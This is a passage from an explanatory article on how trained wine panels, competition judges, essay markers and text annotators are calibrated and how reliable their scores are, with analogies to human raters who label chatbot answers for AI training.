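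That test used the same mixtures the tasters had just memorized. Commercial wines, where many smells compete, are a harder test. On those, the panel's repeatability ranged from 77% to 87% across the present-or-absent terms.

### Scoring in booths and checking the panel

Panellists stop discussing the wines once the real scoring starts. In the study by Yang and colleagues, ten panellists who had completed three training sessions sat in separate booths and scored 24 wines on six attributes from 0 to 5. Each glass held 30 millilitres at 20°C and was covered and labelled with a random three-digit code. Everyone scored each wine twice, but never twice in a row. Each session had 16 glasses, with two or three minutes between them and a longer rest in the middle. The booths stop panellists from copying one another, and the hidden repeats test their reliability.

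The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes rules for most of these steps. *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* (Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the editions from 2012 to 2016. Under ISO 8586, which covers selection and training, a panel leader checks panellists' skills twice a year, ideally has them taste every week, and retrains them after a gap of six weeks or more. ISO 13299, which covers building a sensory profile, recommends 12 panellists and two tastings of each sample.

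ISO 11132 covers monitoring a panel. The leader has the panelists score at least eight attributes of three or four products over two or three sessions. At least two of the products should differ significantly. The panelists have to tell the products apart, agree with one another, repeat their scores within a session, and repeat them between sessions. All four criteria count equally, and a panel that agreed perfectly but couldn't tell the products apart would fail.

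Sensory scientists disagree about how much repetition a trained panel needs. In a recent dispute recounted by Djekic and colleagues, Meyners, Carr and Hasted argued that one tasting per sample is often enough, because repeats from a well-trained panel add little. Critics replied that without repeats a researcher can't separate variation within panellists from variation between them. This objection matters more for preference raters, who often contradict their own earlier judgments.

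Many published studies don't report running these checks. Djekic and colleagues examined 179 trained panels in 174 papers from 16 food science journals. About 12% of the papers reported validating the panel's training, and about 20% reported at least one measure of performance. (One sentence in the body of the review gives 12% as the share that omitted validation, but the abstract and the surrounding text support the reading given here.) For roughly 80% of the panels, the papers didn't state how long training lasted. Twelve papers cited an earlier study for the details, and those earlier studies tended to cite still older ones.

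Some of the panels whose training went unreported were probably trained well enough. Djekic and colleagues deliberately left out the two main journals of sensory science, where authors explain their methods better, and an earlier review of descriptive studies found that under 20% omitted the length of training. In a general food science paper, however, a reader can't infer much from the words "trained panel".

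### Two panels of beginners and twenty red wines

In one experiment with red wine, scores converged session by session. *Monitoring calibration of descriptive sensory panels using distance from target measurements* (Castura, Findlay and Lesschaeve, 2005) explains the measurements, and *Feedback calibration* (Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve, 2007) compares the training methods. Castura and Findlay worked for Compusense, which sells software for sensory testing.

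First, an experienced panel scored 20 commercial red wines on 31 attributes, marking each score on a line from 0 to 100. The panel's average for each attribute of each wine became the target. For example, if the experts averaged 40 for black pepper in one wine, the target was 40.

Sixteen beginners then had ten two-hour sessions of basic training together and were split by lottery into two panels of eight. Over the next three weeks, both panels scored wines in booths, tasting five wines at a time, in ten training sessions and four evaluation sessions. One panel got immediate feedback on a screen, where an ellipse marked the acceptable range on the scale. The other got a more conventional debriefing at the end of each session. The feedback covered only ten of the 20 wines, since too much feedback can overwhelm people.

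Castura and colleagues measured progress in two main ways:

distance from target = |score − target|

distance from range = |score − target| − r, or 0 if the score is within r of the target

Here r is the allowance on each side of the target. One way to set it is to use the smallest difference between two wines that the expert panel's scores could reliably separate. Suppose the target for pepper is 40 and r is 12, so the range is 28 to 52. A panellist who scores the wine 58 is 18 points from the target and 6 points outside the range. A panellist who scores it 48 is 8 points from the target, but the distance from range is 0 because the score is as good as an expert's.

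In both panels, the average distance from target across all panellists, wines and attributes fell by more than half. The panels' letters presumably stand for "experimental" (immediate feedback) and "control" (debriefing).

| Training session | Panel E | Panel C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
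| 8 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| 9 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

In the last session, each panel put 60% of its scores inside the acceptable range. Scores missed the range by about 3 points on average, counting those inside it as zero. The most accurate panellist was in range 90% of the time and the least accurate 40%, although both sat on the same panel and had the same training.

The beginners' scores moved much closer to the experts', and it made little difference whether they got feedback immediately or at the end of the session. The experiment can't show how much they would have improved without feedback, because both panels had it. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the line scale.

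Some of the improvement may also have come from memory. If the training sessions used only the ten wines with feedback, each wine came up about five times, often enough for panellists to start remembering the answers. Castura and colleagues report distances only for training days, so we can't tell from them how well the skill carried over to the other ten wines.

The target may also be off, because it is the average opinion of another panel. Castura and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are only as good as the targets. Most of the 31 attributes have no chemical check like rotundone for pepper, so an "accurate" score for them is one close to what the experts said. An answer key for preference raters has the same weakness.

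In the conference abstract *Calibrated descriptive analysis stabilizes sensory profiles across panels*, Findlay (2005) reported that calibration also makes whole panels interchangeable. Two panels of 11 scored 20 white wines three times each, and swapping one panel's wine profiles for the other's gave comparable results. Findlay had a commercial interest in the method and did not report on a panel trained any other way, so ordinary training might have worked as well.

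### Scores can converge without better tasting

Castura and colleagues warn that a falling distance from target can be misleading. If the targets for an attribute all lie in one part of the scale, panellists can get closer to them just by learning to mark that part.

Suppose five wines have honey targets of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. A beginner who can't smell any difference between them marks all five at 50, which is 30 points off on average. After some feedback, the beginner marks all five at 20 and is off by an average of only 2.4 points. The average distance from the targets has fallen by more than 90%, although the beginner still can't tell the wines apart.

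In the experiment's sixth session, panel E's scores were closer to their targets for honey than for any other aroma except smoky, after adjusting for the width of each attribute's acceptable range. The average adjusted distance was 2.9 for honey and 5.6 across all attributes. (Given the panel's other results, these averages look too large to be multiples of the range, so the ranking is safer to use than the numbers.) Yet the panel's honey scores did not distinguish the five wines (p = 0.817). If the wines had been identical in honey aroma, differences at least this large would have turned up about 82% of the time.

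The beginners may have been right to score these five wines alike for honey. The expert panel could tell the full set of 20 wines apart by honey (p = 0.028), but it hadn't separated these five either. The distance from target would be small whether the wines were alike or the beginners had missed a real difference, so Castura and colleagues recommend checking it against tests of discrimination and disagreement.

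In that session, panel E separated the five wines on only 7 of 31 attributes at the usual 5% significance level, and black pepper was not among them. With eight half-trained people and five wines, the test could easily have missed a real difference. But the average distance had already dropped from 19.9 to 11.5 by then, and someone who looked only at that figure would have thought the panel was doing very well.

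The opposite happened with pungent flavor. Panel E was far from its targets but still distinguished the wines at a lenient 10% significance level (p = 0.095). Nearly half of the distance came from one panellist, who used a different part of the scale from everyone else. If that panellist scored every wine too high or too low by the same amount, the error is an offset, and the same correction would not improve pairwise labels.

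Preference raters could also converge falsely. If nearly every answer in a training set deserves a 4 out of 5, raters can match the key by giving 4s without reading closely. When comparing pairs, they might notice that the key usually favors the longer answer and choose by length. To catch this, a developer would have to include pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

### How much the standards themselves contribute

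Researchers disagree on how much training improves people's ability to tell products apart. Ares and Varela list eight studies in which it helped and three in which it made no difference. They cite a 1994 study by Wolters and Allchurch as finding no effect on discrimination between products, while Djekic and colleagues cite the same study to support the claim that training can improve agreement, repeatability and discrimination.

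Ares and Varela think trained panellists do better mainly because they know the test procedure and have a better vocabulary. They cite work by Chollet, Valentin and Abdi in which trained people were no better than consumers at telling apart samples of a kind they had not trained on. If that holds for judging text, practice on one kind of question may not help raters much with another.

Raters who agree more closely may also discriminate less well. Ares and Varela describe a comparison by Zamora and Guirao in which a trained wine panel agreed more than a group of wine experts, but the experts discriminated better among attributes. Ares and Varela also review a study of vanilla milk desserts in which most consumers couldn't use a line scale to show differences in texture, yet their average scores showed the same differences between samples as a trained panel's.

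Djekic and colleagues suggest at least 10 hours of training and cite Chambers and co-authors (2004) on the need for enough hours. But they also cite Labbe and co-authors (2004), one of the studies that found a benefit, for the view that performance should decide when training ends. In studies that Ares and Varela review, the first few sessions seem to bring the biggest gains in discrimination and agreement. The two red-wine panels had already trained for 20 hours before anyone plotted their distances, so the table doesn't include their early gains. They went on improving for weeks.

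The experiment by Lestringant and co-authors comes closer than this evidence to isolating the effect of the reference standards. Ting reports that ten minutes with the standards made amateurs, experienced tasters and even the panel that had devised the standards better at describing wine in words. Ten minutes leaves little time for practice or discussion, so the standards probably account for most of the improvement.

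The reference standards seem to have mainly changed the tasters' vocabulary. Experienced tasters used 36 terms to distinguish a set of wines, while experienced tasters who had trained with standards made the same distinctions with 10. The second group had stopped using several words for one smell, but it was no better at telling the wines apart. These results also don't show that a short session with standards would make intensity scores converge, which took the red-wine panels weeks of feedback.

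A researcher could measure how the standards affect those scores by giving two groups the same wines, training time, discussion and feedback, but giving the standards to only one group. Neither the red-wine experiment nor the ten-minute one did this.

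## Why scores for overall wine quality stay inconsistent

At a wine competition, judges score each wine for overall quality, and the score usually decides whether the wine wins a medal. Judges are not very good at giving the same wine the same score twice. Their scoring is closer to an AI rater's choice between two answers than a descriptive panel's work is, because both are holistic judgements.

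### The same wine, scored again

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. The judges worked in panels of four, and each panel received a flight of 30 wines that included sets of three glasses from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges consistently scored the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

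The first figure slightly understates the judges' consistency, because a small change in score can cross a medal boundary. If silver started at 90 points, a judge who gave the same wine 89, 90 and 91 would fail the test even though the scores differ by only two points. But a small change can't explain a move from bronze to gold, because the scores must span the whole silver range. Hodgson also found that only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the wine.

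Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. One likely reason is that a bad enough fault ruins a wine however a judge weighs its other qualities, much as raters with different priorities will still agree when one answer is far more accurate. Faults are also easier to teach than excellence, because wineries can buy kits of common taints and faults but no equivalent for excellence. *Practical sensory evaluation in the winery* (Cowey and Travis, 2008) recommends using these kits to find out what each taster is sensitive to and to train them.

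Experts also seem to disagree more about what makes a wine excellent than about what makes it poor. In *Using Content Analysis to Characterise the Sensory Typicity and Quality Judgements* (2019), Souza Gonzaga, Capone and colleagues had 11 Australian wine professionals describe and score 84 Cabernet Sauvignons, then compared their notes with 2,598 published reviews. They converted all the scores into medals and looked at which words went with each medal. The professionals' and reviewers' descriptions matched least well for gold and more closely at the lower end of the scale. The two groups scored different sets of wines, so the comparison is evidence of what they associate with quality, not of how often they would give a wine the same medal.

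*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) is a larger study of repeat scores. It uses 15 years of scores from 571 experienced tasters, three-quarters of them winemakers, who took a course at the Australian Wine Research Institute. The tasters knew they were being tested but didn't know which wines in the long flights were duplicates. They scored overall quality on a 20-point scale and could weigh the different aspects of a wine however they chose.

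Two-thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation between their first and second scores for red wines, but only half did for whites. Still, most tasters' two scores were fairly close, and not because they gave every wine a similar score. Gawel and Godden suspect that color helped with the reds, since deeper color tends to go with more flavor and is easy to see both times. If so, tasters were more reliable on reds partly because they used an easy cue. Someone rating AI answers who always picks the longer one would be reliable for a similar reason.

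Even a significant correlation can leave a lot of noise. If a taster's scores have a standard deviation of s and a repeat correlation of r, then:

typical gap between two scores for the same wine = s × √(2(1 − r))

typical gap between scores for two different wines = s × √2

If a taster's repeat scores for the same wines have a correlation of r, their two scores for one wine would typically differ by √(1 − r) times as much as their scores for two wines picked at random. For a correlation of 0.50, that is about 71% as much, so a gap of a point or two between wines means little if it comes from one taster. In *Wine ratings and commercial reality*, De Nicoló (2024) asks whether a 91-point wine is really different from an 89-point one, and uses a whole panel's scores to sort wines into classes that differ by a statistically significant amount.

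### How wine judges compare with other professionals

Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, compared studies of wine judges with research on medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. Reliability (how well people agree with themselves) and consensus (how well they agree with one another) were both substantially lower in wine on average, although individuals varied enormously in every field. Reliability was higher than consensus in every field. Ashton concludes that there is little support for calling experienced wine judges experts.

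Lasting differences in taste would produce this kind of gap between reliability and consensus. Random error also lowers consensus, as it does among preference raters. The correlation between two judges' scores can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If each judge's repeat scores correlate at 0.50, the two judges can't be expected to correlate with each other above 0.50, even if their tastes are identical.

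Ashton's comparison is somewhat unfair to the wine judges, because a correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how careful the person is. An auditor who sees both healthy and nearly bankrupt companies can be reliable more easily than a judge tasting 30 decent Chardonnays. Weather forecasters also find out the next day whether they were right, while a wine judge who gives a silver never learns whether it should have been a gold, because the medal can only be checked against other judges' opinions.

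Judges often work in poor conditions too. Cowey and Travis advise tasters to take six or seven wines at a session, and to rest if there are more. Hodgson's judges had flights of 30. The professionals in the Cabernet study tasted 84 wines in one morning, at about two minutes each, and had to write notes as well as a score. Fatigue probably causes some of the inconsistency, and a competition could reduce it without changing anyone's idea of quality.

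### Naming the attribute is not enough

Tasters without panel training can have trouble repeating their scores for named attributes like vanilla, as well as for overall quality. Inconsistent quality scores therefore don't by themselves show that quality is harder to judge.

Gawel, Royal and Leske, in *Wine Aroma Profiles of a Chardonnay Wine*, asked 43 winemakers, whom they describe as "untrained but experienced", to score one Chardonnay that had spent ten months in four types of oak. The winemakers scored vanilla, spice, toast, butter, fruit, coconut, texture and overall oak character. A descriptive panel could learn most of these terms from reference standards, but the winemakers were not a calibrated panel. Gawel and colleagues based their results only on tasters whose repeat scores were reproducible, which suggests that some tasters' scores were not.

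The wines were also unusually similar, which lowers the correlation between a taster's repeated scores even when the taster makes no more random error than usual. For example, if random error has a variance of 1, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.50 when the variance from differences the taster perceives between the wines falls from 4 to 1.

The tasters who remained did well as a group. They gave the highest coconut rating to the wine from one of the American oak barrels, which contained 205 micrograms per litre of a coconut-smelling compound, compared with 51 to 75 for the other three. They also found this wine the toastiest, and it contained by far the most guaiacol, which smells of smoke. The averages of all 43 tasters may have been less accurate.

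This leaves the comparison between description and quality unsettled. A proper comparison would have the same people score both on the same wines, before and after the same amount of training. The oak study does suggest that splitting quality into named parts doesn't by itself make everyone reliable. The beginners trained on red wine needed weeks of feedback before their attribute scores came close to the experts'. It is unclear whether quality judges could be trained this way, because it is hard to see what the reference standard would be for much of what they mean by quality.

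### Why nobody can mix a standard for balance

Wine experts praise wines for balance, complexity and typicality. Brand, Panzeri and Buica (2020) point out in *Wine Quality Drivers* that wine tasters borrowed the first two terms from art. They say people judge quality indirectly, through a wine's color, aroma, taste and mouthfeel, which count for different amounts. They add that experts may agree on which characteristics make a wine better but still give different scores because their concepts of quality differ.

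A panel leader can teach "black pepper" with the compound rotundone because more rotundone makes a wine smell more peppery, at least to people who can smell it. No ingredient can teach balance this way, because balance depends on how a wine's attributes relate to each other. Adding acid improves a flat, sugary wine but spoils one that is already sharp.

As a toy version, suppose balance depended only on acidity and sweetness, each scored from 0 to 10:

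imbalance = |acidity − sweetness|

A wine that scores 3 for both sweetness and acidity is as balanced as one that scores 8 for both, because each has an imbalance of zero. Yet the first is mild and dry, while the second is intensely sweet and sharp. If the panel leader poured only the first as the standard for "perfectly balanced", panellists might well conclude that balanced wines are mild. Even if the leader poured both and a dozen other balanced wines, panellists would have to work out for themselves what the wines had in common.

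Complexity has a similar problem. A panel leader can make a plain wine more complex by adding clove, but the standard then smells of clove, and a wine can be complex without it. Real balance is also harder than the simplified version because it involves tannin, alcohol and fruit, and tasters disagree about how much each should count.

Many of the qualities people want in a chatbot's answer also depend on the question and the reader. The right length varies with the question, and the word "wavelength" suits a physics student better than a ten-year-old. An anchor example can show one good match between an answer and its reader, but raters may focus on its surface features and start favoring answers of about that length whatever the question.

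### Defining balance in words

Sensory scientists can use a written definition to score balance when they have no reference standard for it. In *Integrating sensory analysis and voltammetry to explore oxidative susceptibility in red wines*, Bueno, Sáenz-Navajas and colleagues (2026) trained 12 experienced assessors on prepared standards for attributes like dried fruit, bitterness and astringency. No reference existed for "in-mouth balance", so they defined it through "edges", which are levels of acidity, astringency or bitterness that are too high or too low. They also described five points on the scale, including 0 for a wine with one very significant edge or several significant ones, 5 for a balanced wine with some slight edge, and 10 for a wine with no edges.

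The definition of balance worked better than one might expect. The panel tasted 12 red wines before and after the researchers oxidised them, and the average balance score fell from 5.2 to 4.4. The F statistic, which compares the effect of the treatment with the noise in the scores, was 8.1 for balance but only 4.4 for astringency, which had a physical standard. This suggests that a trained panel can use a carefully worded attribute to detect a real difference. It doesn't prove that words are as good as standards, because oxidation may have changed balance more than it changed astringency.

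Several things helped, however. The assessors were all researchers with long experience of describing wine, and Bueno and colleagues had a rule for excluding anyone whose scores didn't fit the panel's general pattern. The definition also made scoring balance close to counting faults, and the panel had already learned two of the three possible faults, bitterness and astringency, from standards. The word "unsuitable" still leaves room for personal taste, but much less than an undefined "balance" would.

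The narrower definition also covers less of what experts value. In another part of the experiment, the researchers kept the wines at 35°C without oxygen for ten weeks. The panel's balance scores rose only from 5.2 to 5.3, but a separate group of 12 wine experts scored the heated wines lower on overall quality, at 5.0 instead of 5.5. The panel had found less fresh fruit in the heated wines. In-mouth balance was never meant to include fresh fruit, but its loss could explain the lower quality scores.

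Bueno and colleagues made a physical reference for one evaluative attribute, the total strength of a wine's pleasant smells. They mixed aroma compounds into something like red wine and told the panel that it stood for 5 out of 10. This shows panellists how strong a 5 is, but when a wine smells of leather, they still have to decide whether leather is pleasant.

### Typical of what?

Typicality is how good an example a wine is of its category. Experts can agree on it only if they have roughly the same category in mind. *Exploring the Typicality, Sensory Space, and Chemical Composition of Swedish Solaris Wines* (Garrido-Bañuelos, Ballester and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do for Solaris, a hybrid grape with a short history that survives frost. It is the most planted grape in Sweden, where the first vineyards date only from 1999.

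Sixteen Swedish wine experts, mostly local producers, blind-tasted 12 white wines, five of them Swedish Solaris. They marked each wine on a line from 0 ("very atypical" of Solaris) to 100 ("very typical"). The wines' average scores all fell between 41 and 57, and the differences between wines were not statistically significant. These averages don't show that the experts found every wine moderately typical, because high and low marks can average out to the middle.

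Individual scores varied more. Garrido-Bañuelos and colleagues sorted the experts into clusters of six, four and six people by how they scored the wines. Only one cluster, of six experts, distinguished the wines significantly. Those six rated one Solaris the most typical and another the least. Judging by the experts' descriptions, the first was in an oaky style and the second in a greener style that smelled of herbs. A third style was fruity. The experts may not have shared an idea of a typical Solaris because Solaris has no single style.

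The clusters should be interpreted with caution, because a clustering program will find groups even among people who differ only by chance, and the study had only 16 experts. The experts also seem to have scored each wine only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether someone in the "oaky" group would still be in it a week later. Testing for differences inside a cluster with the same scores used to form it also makes a significant result more likely.

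Someone with enough authority could settle the question by decree. Cowey and Travis give similar advice to winemakers choosing between blends: they should decide on the style first, then choose the wine that suits it best rather than the one they like. This works because a winery is entitled to choose its style. An AI developer can likewise tell raters that answers should be brief and informal. The raters would then agree more, but they would be judging whether an answer fits the developer's chosen style, not its overall quality.

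### Averaging without calibrating

Competitions and researchers can get steadier scores more simply by averaging the scores of several judges. *Evaluation of Wine Quality Using a Small-Panel Hedonic Scaling Method* (Lawless, Liu and Goldwyn, 1997) describes a test in which small panels scored how much they liked each of 14 American Sauvignon Blancs. The method distinguished between the wines with good reliability.

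Averaging works because one judge's random error is as likely to be too high as too low. When k judges' errors are independent, the error variance of their mean is 1/k of one judge's, while the differences between the wines stay the same size. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a longer test would be, turns this into a prediction for a panel:

reliability of the mean of k judges = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

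Here r is the reliability of a single judge. For six judges with an r of 0.50, the formula gives 3 / 3.5, or 0.86. The table shows its predictions for less and more reliable judges.

| Number of judges | Each judge's reliability is 0.30 | Each judge's reliability is 0.50 | Each judge's reliability is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

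Real groups may not follow the formula closely. Gawel and Godden combined their tasters' scores in groups of three, the size of an Australian show panel, and found that consistency improved for reds, although each taster could still weigh a wine's qualities differently. The improvement was less clear for whites, even though the formula predicts a gain whenever judges are at all reliable.

Averaging also does not reliably separate wines that are close in quality. Brand and colleagues gave the ten winners of a South African Pinotage competition and five low-scoring entries to 20 experts, none of whom had judged the wines in the competition. The average scores ranged from 12.4 to 15.8 out of 20, and the only statistically clear differences were between wines near the two ends of that range. One of the low-scoring entries averaged slightly higher than two winners. Another wine that scored well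 on average got a 7 from one expert.

### What the average hides

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that judges all measure the same thing equally well and differ only by independent random errors. If judges also have lasting personal tastes, a panel's mean scores will be less repeatable than the formula predicts.

The means may still repeat well enough to hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose a judge's scores have a variance of 100, made up of 25 from opinions that all judges share, 25 from the judge's own lasting tastes and 50 from random error. The first two parts repeat, so the judge's reliability is 0.50, and the formula predicts 0.86 for a panel of six. In the mean of six judges, the shared part stays at 25, the personal part shrinks to 4.2 and the random part to 8.3:

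| Comparison | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 25 / 100 | 0.25 |
| The same six judges, tasting again | (25 + 4.2) / 37.5 | 0.78 |
| Two different panels of six | 25 / 37.5 | 0.67 |

Any two judges on the panel would agree rather poorly about quality, even though the panel's mean scores repeat at 0.78. A competition organizer who saw those means might mistake their repeatability for agreement among the judges. Retesting the same panel can't reveal the disagreement, because the panel has the same mix of tastes both times.

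Lawless and colleagues used a better check, which was to compare different panels. Three panels with long experience of wine judging agreed well about the 14 wines. A fourth panel, of wine consumers without special training, gave more variable scores, and its averages matched the others less closely. Experienced judges therefore seem to share something even without a reference standard for quality, though it could as easily be the taste of the wine trade as a better ability to judge quality. Whatever they share is close to liking, since the method's mean scores had a correlation of 0.94 with mean scores from a traditional 20-point quality procedure.

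Adding judges makes the average score more precise but doesn't make the judges' priorities more alike. The Swedish experts also scored the 12 wines for quality, and one Solaris came last on average, even though a cluster of six of the 16 experts rated it the best. With 160 such experts, the wine might have come last even more reliably, and readers still couldn't have told from the ranking that over a third of the experts preferred it to all the others.

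The same thing can happen when a developer collects several labels for each pair of chatbot answers. If every rater independently has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of three will pick it 78% of the time and a majority of five 84% of the time, so the developer gets more accurate labels without training anyone. But suppose half of the raters care most about accuracy and choose answer A 73% of the time, while the other half care more about concision and choose it 27% of the time. As the developer adds raters, the share choosing A approaches 50%, just as it would if the two answers were equally good and everyone were guessing.

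## What training does for people who judge written work

People who appraise employees, mark essays or label text learn from examples with agreed scores, rather than from physical samples like those that wine tasters smell. A new marker might read an essay that experienced colleagues scored 4 out of 6 and their reasons for that score. Researchers have tested such training for decades, mostly on judgements that people make one criterion at a time.

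### Frame-of-reference training

Employers often ask assessors to score people on dimensions such as leadership and decisiveness. Frame-of-reference training gives the assessors a common idea of what good and bad performance look like on each dimension. A session can take as little as 45 minutes:

1. The trainer hands out the rating scales and reads the definition of each dimension aloud.
2. The trainer describes behavior that would earn a high or a low score. For leadership, a good sign is a manager who states the purpose of a meeting and asks for the employee's views.
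3. The assessors watch a video of someone who does well on some dimensions and badly on others, and they score each one.
4. They put their scores on a whiteboard and discuss the differences.
5. The trainer gives the target score for each dimension, which experts agreed beforehand, and explains it.

Wine panels learn in much the same way. In rater training, the definitions serve as the lexicon, the described behavior replaces the reference standards, and the experts' targets provide the feedback.

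Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, compared an early version of accuracy training with a program that warned assessors about common rating errors. Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to one program, the other, both or neither, then had them score videotaped performances. Accuracy training made scores more accurate and less lenient. Error training made scores look more careful by reducing halo, the habit of letting one impression influence every score, but it did not make them more accurate.

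Later reviews pooled many such experiments. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled more than four times as many studies and found a smaller effect, about 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 makes the average trained assessor more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones, compared with about 80% for an effect of 0.83.

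Accuracy here means closeness to the experts' targets. Assessors who move toward the same targets will usually also agree more with each other, but these figures don't measure that agreement directly.

Roch and colleagues also found that the improvement depends on how researchers define accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which uses the correlation between an assessor's scores and the targets on each dimension. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a gain on this measure can't come from correcting an assessor's general leniency. It doesn't change preference labels either, so this measure is more relevant to them.

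The size of the effect doesn't show how much the examples contribute. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, argue that earlier experiments made it too easy for training to look effective because their control groups weren't rigorous. They separated the components of the training and found that repeated practice at rating improved accuracy. An assessor who practiced on several videos may therefore do better than one who heard a general talk, regardless of what the trainer said about target scores. Experiments on wine panels also leave unclear how much reference standards add to practice and feedback.

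### Anchor papers

Exam boards train essay markers with anchor papers, which are real answers whose scores senior markers have agreed on. New markers read examples for different points on the scale, with the reasons for each score. They then score practice papers without seeing the agreed scores, and discuss any mismatches. During live marking, a supervisor may mix in more papers with agreed scores to find markers whose standards have drifted.

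Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced markers of an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. They scored overlapping sets drawn from 60 essays, before and after training. Each essay got separate scores for content, rhetorical control and language.

The overlap let Cushing Weigle estimate each marker's severity. FACETS, the program used for the analysis, fits a model of this kind:

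ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = essay quality − marker severity − criterion difficulty − step difficulty

P_k is the probability that the marker gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. Step difficulty accounts for some scores being harder to reach than others. If the right-hand side is 0, the two scores are equally likely. For a marker one unit harsher, it is −1, so the odds of the higher score are exp(−1), or about 0.37 to 1. When this marker gives one of the two scores, it is the higher one only 27% of the time.

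The program also measures how much each marker's scores differ from the model's predictions. A marker who is always equally harsh can do very well on this measure of consistency.

Before training, the inexperienced markers were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap, and most markers became more consistent, but markers still differed significantly in severity. Weigle concluded that training is better at making a marker's scores predictable than at making different markers give identical scores. In an earlier study from 1994, Weigle asked markers to think aloud and found that training clarified the scoring criteria and changed what they expected of student writing.

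Since all 16 markers received the training, some of the improvement could have come from practice. Sugita (2012), in *Effects of Rater Training on Raters' Severity, Consistency, and Biased Interactions*, compared five trained markers with five untrained ones on 40 pieces of writing. Similarly, the trained markers were more consistent, but differences in severity remained. With only five people in each group, one erratic marker could strongly affect the result.

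More experience may not remove the differences in severity between raters either. Eckes, a language-testing researcher, cites several studies in which the differences remained after training, and another in which they persisted for three years.

This record is less disappointing for preference labels than for exams. A harsh marker can unfairly fail a student, but harshness doesn't affect the result when one rater compares two chatbot answers. The inconsistency that training reduced does affect such comparisons, whether it comes from random slips or from a lasting fondness for certain kinds of essay.

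The markers scored content, rhetorical control and language separately, though, using predefined standards for each, whereas preference raters usually give a single verdict. Eckes cites research in which differences between raters accounted for an average of 49% of score variance when raters had to make inferences, as in global ratings of achievement. Training that helps raters apply a defined criterion may help less when they have to decide how much each criterion matters.

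### Revised guidelines and worked examples

People who label text for AI research usually get written guidelines, sometimes with examples. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) measured agreement as they improved their guidelines for *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*. Annotators looked for "lazy thinking" in reviews of research papers, such as calling a result unoriginal without naming any earlier work. They read passages of one to five sentences and assigned each to a category of lazy thinking, or to none.

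Two doctoral students labelled passages in three rounds while the guidelines were still being developed. A new group of doctoral students, who had not helped write the guidelines, later labelled the same passages. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each round.

| Round | What the annotators had | Passages | Original annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conference's existing guidelines | 50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
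| 2 | Fuller descriptions, clearer names and extra categories | The same 50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | The second-round guidelines plus an example for each category | 50 new ones | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In the first round, annotators usually agreed that a harmless passage was harmless, but struggled to agree on what was wrong with a bad one. Renaming labels helped in some cases. For example, agreement rose when the researchers extended the label for complaints about language errors to cover writing style. A wine panel improves its terms in a similar way when it replaces "vegetal" with separate words for green pepper and cabbage.

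The results from the new annotators are valuable because people who write guidelines together learn things from their discussions that they never write down. The new annotators missed those discussions and still improved almost as much.

The evidence that the examples caused the largest gain is weaker. The third round also used different passages, which may have been easier, and by then everyone had had more practice. In the second round, the annotators had the advantage of seeing the same passages again. Because each figure is based on only 50 passages, the standard error of the difference between 0.38 and 0.52 is about 0.11 by a rough calculation. The new annotators' similar gain doesn't rule out easier passages, since they labelled the same set. To isolate the effect of the examples, Purkayastha and colleagues would have needed another group to label the third set without them.

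Agreement can also rise sharply without any new training. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated how subjective 1,000 Estonian texts were, from 0 to 100. The correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.525 to 0.627. In a pilot with 60 texts, two annotators had received three example texts, for the two ends and the middle of the scale, and their scores had a correlation of 0.86. But a third of the pilot texts were news stories and opinion pieces chosen partly to represent the ends of the scale, so the pilot doesn't show that the examples produced the high agreement.

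The researchers then picked 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. They added 30 less disputed texts for comparison and, four months after the first ratings, asked the annotators to score all 250 again. Two of them did, and the correlation between their scores on these texts rose from either 0.15 or 0.24 (the article's table and text give different figures) to 0.678.

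Gailit and colleagues report no new training or examples between the two ratings. Much of the rise probably comes from choosing texts with extreme disagreement. If two people each toss a coin 100 times, they will match on about half of the tosses. If they repeat only the tosses that didn't match, their agreement on those will rise from 0% to about 50%, though neither has learned anything. Similarly, many texts with extreme disagreement received an unusual score that the annotator wouldn't repeat. The same two annotators had a correlation of 0.627 on all 1,000 texts, so 0.678 is close to their normal level.

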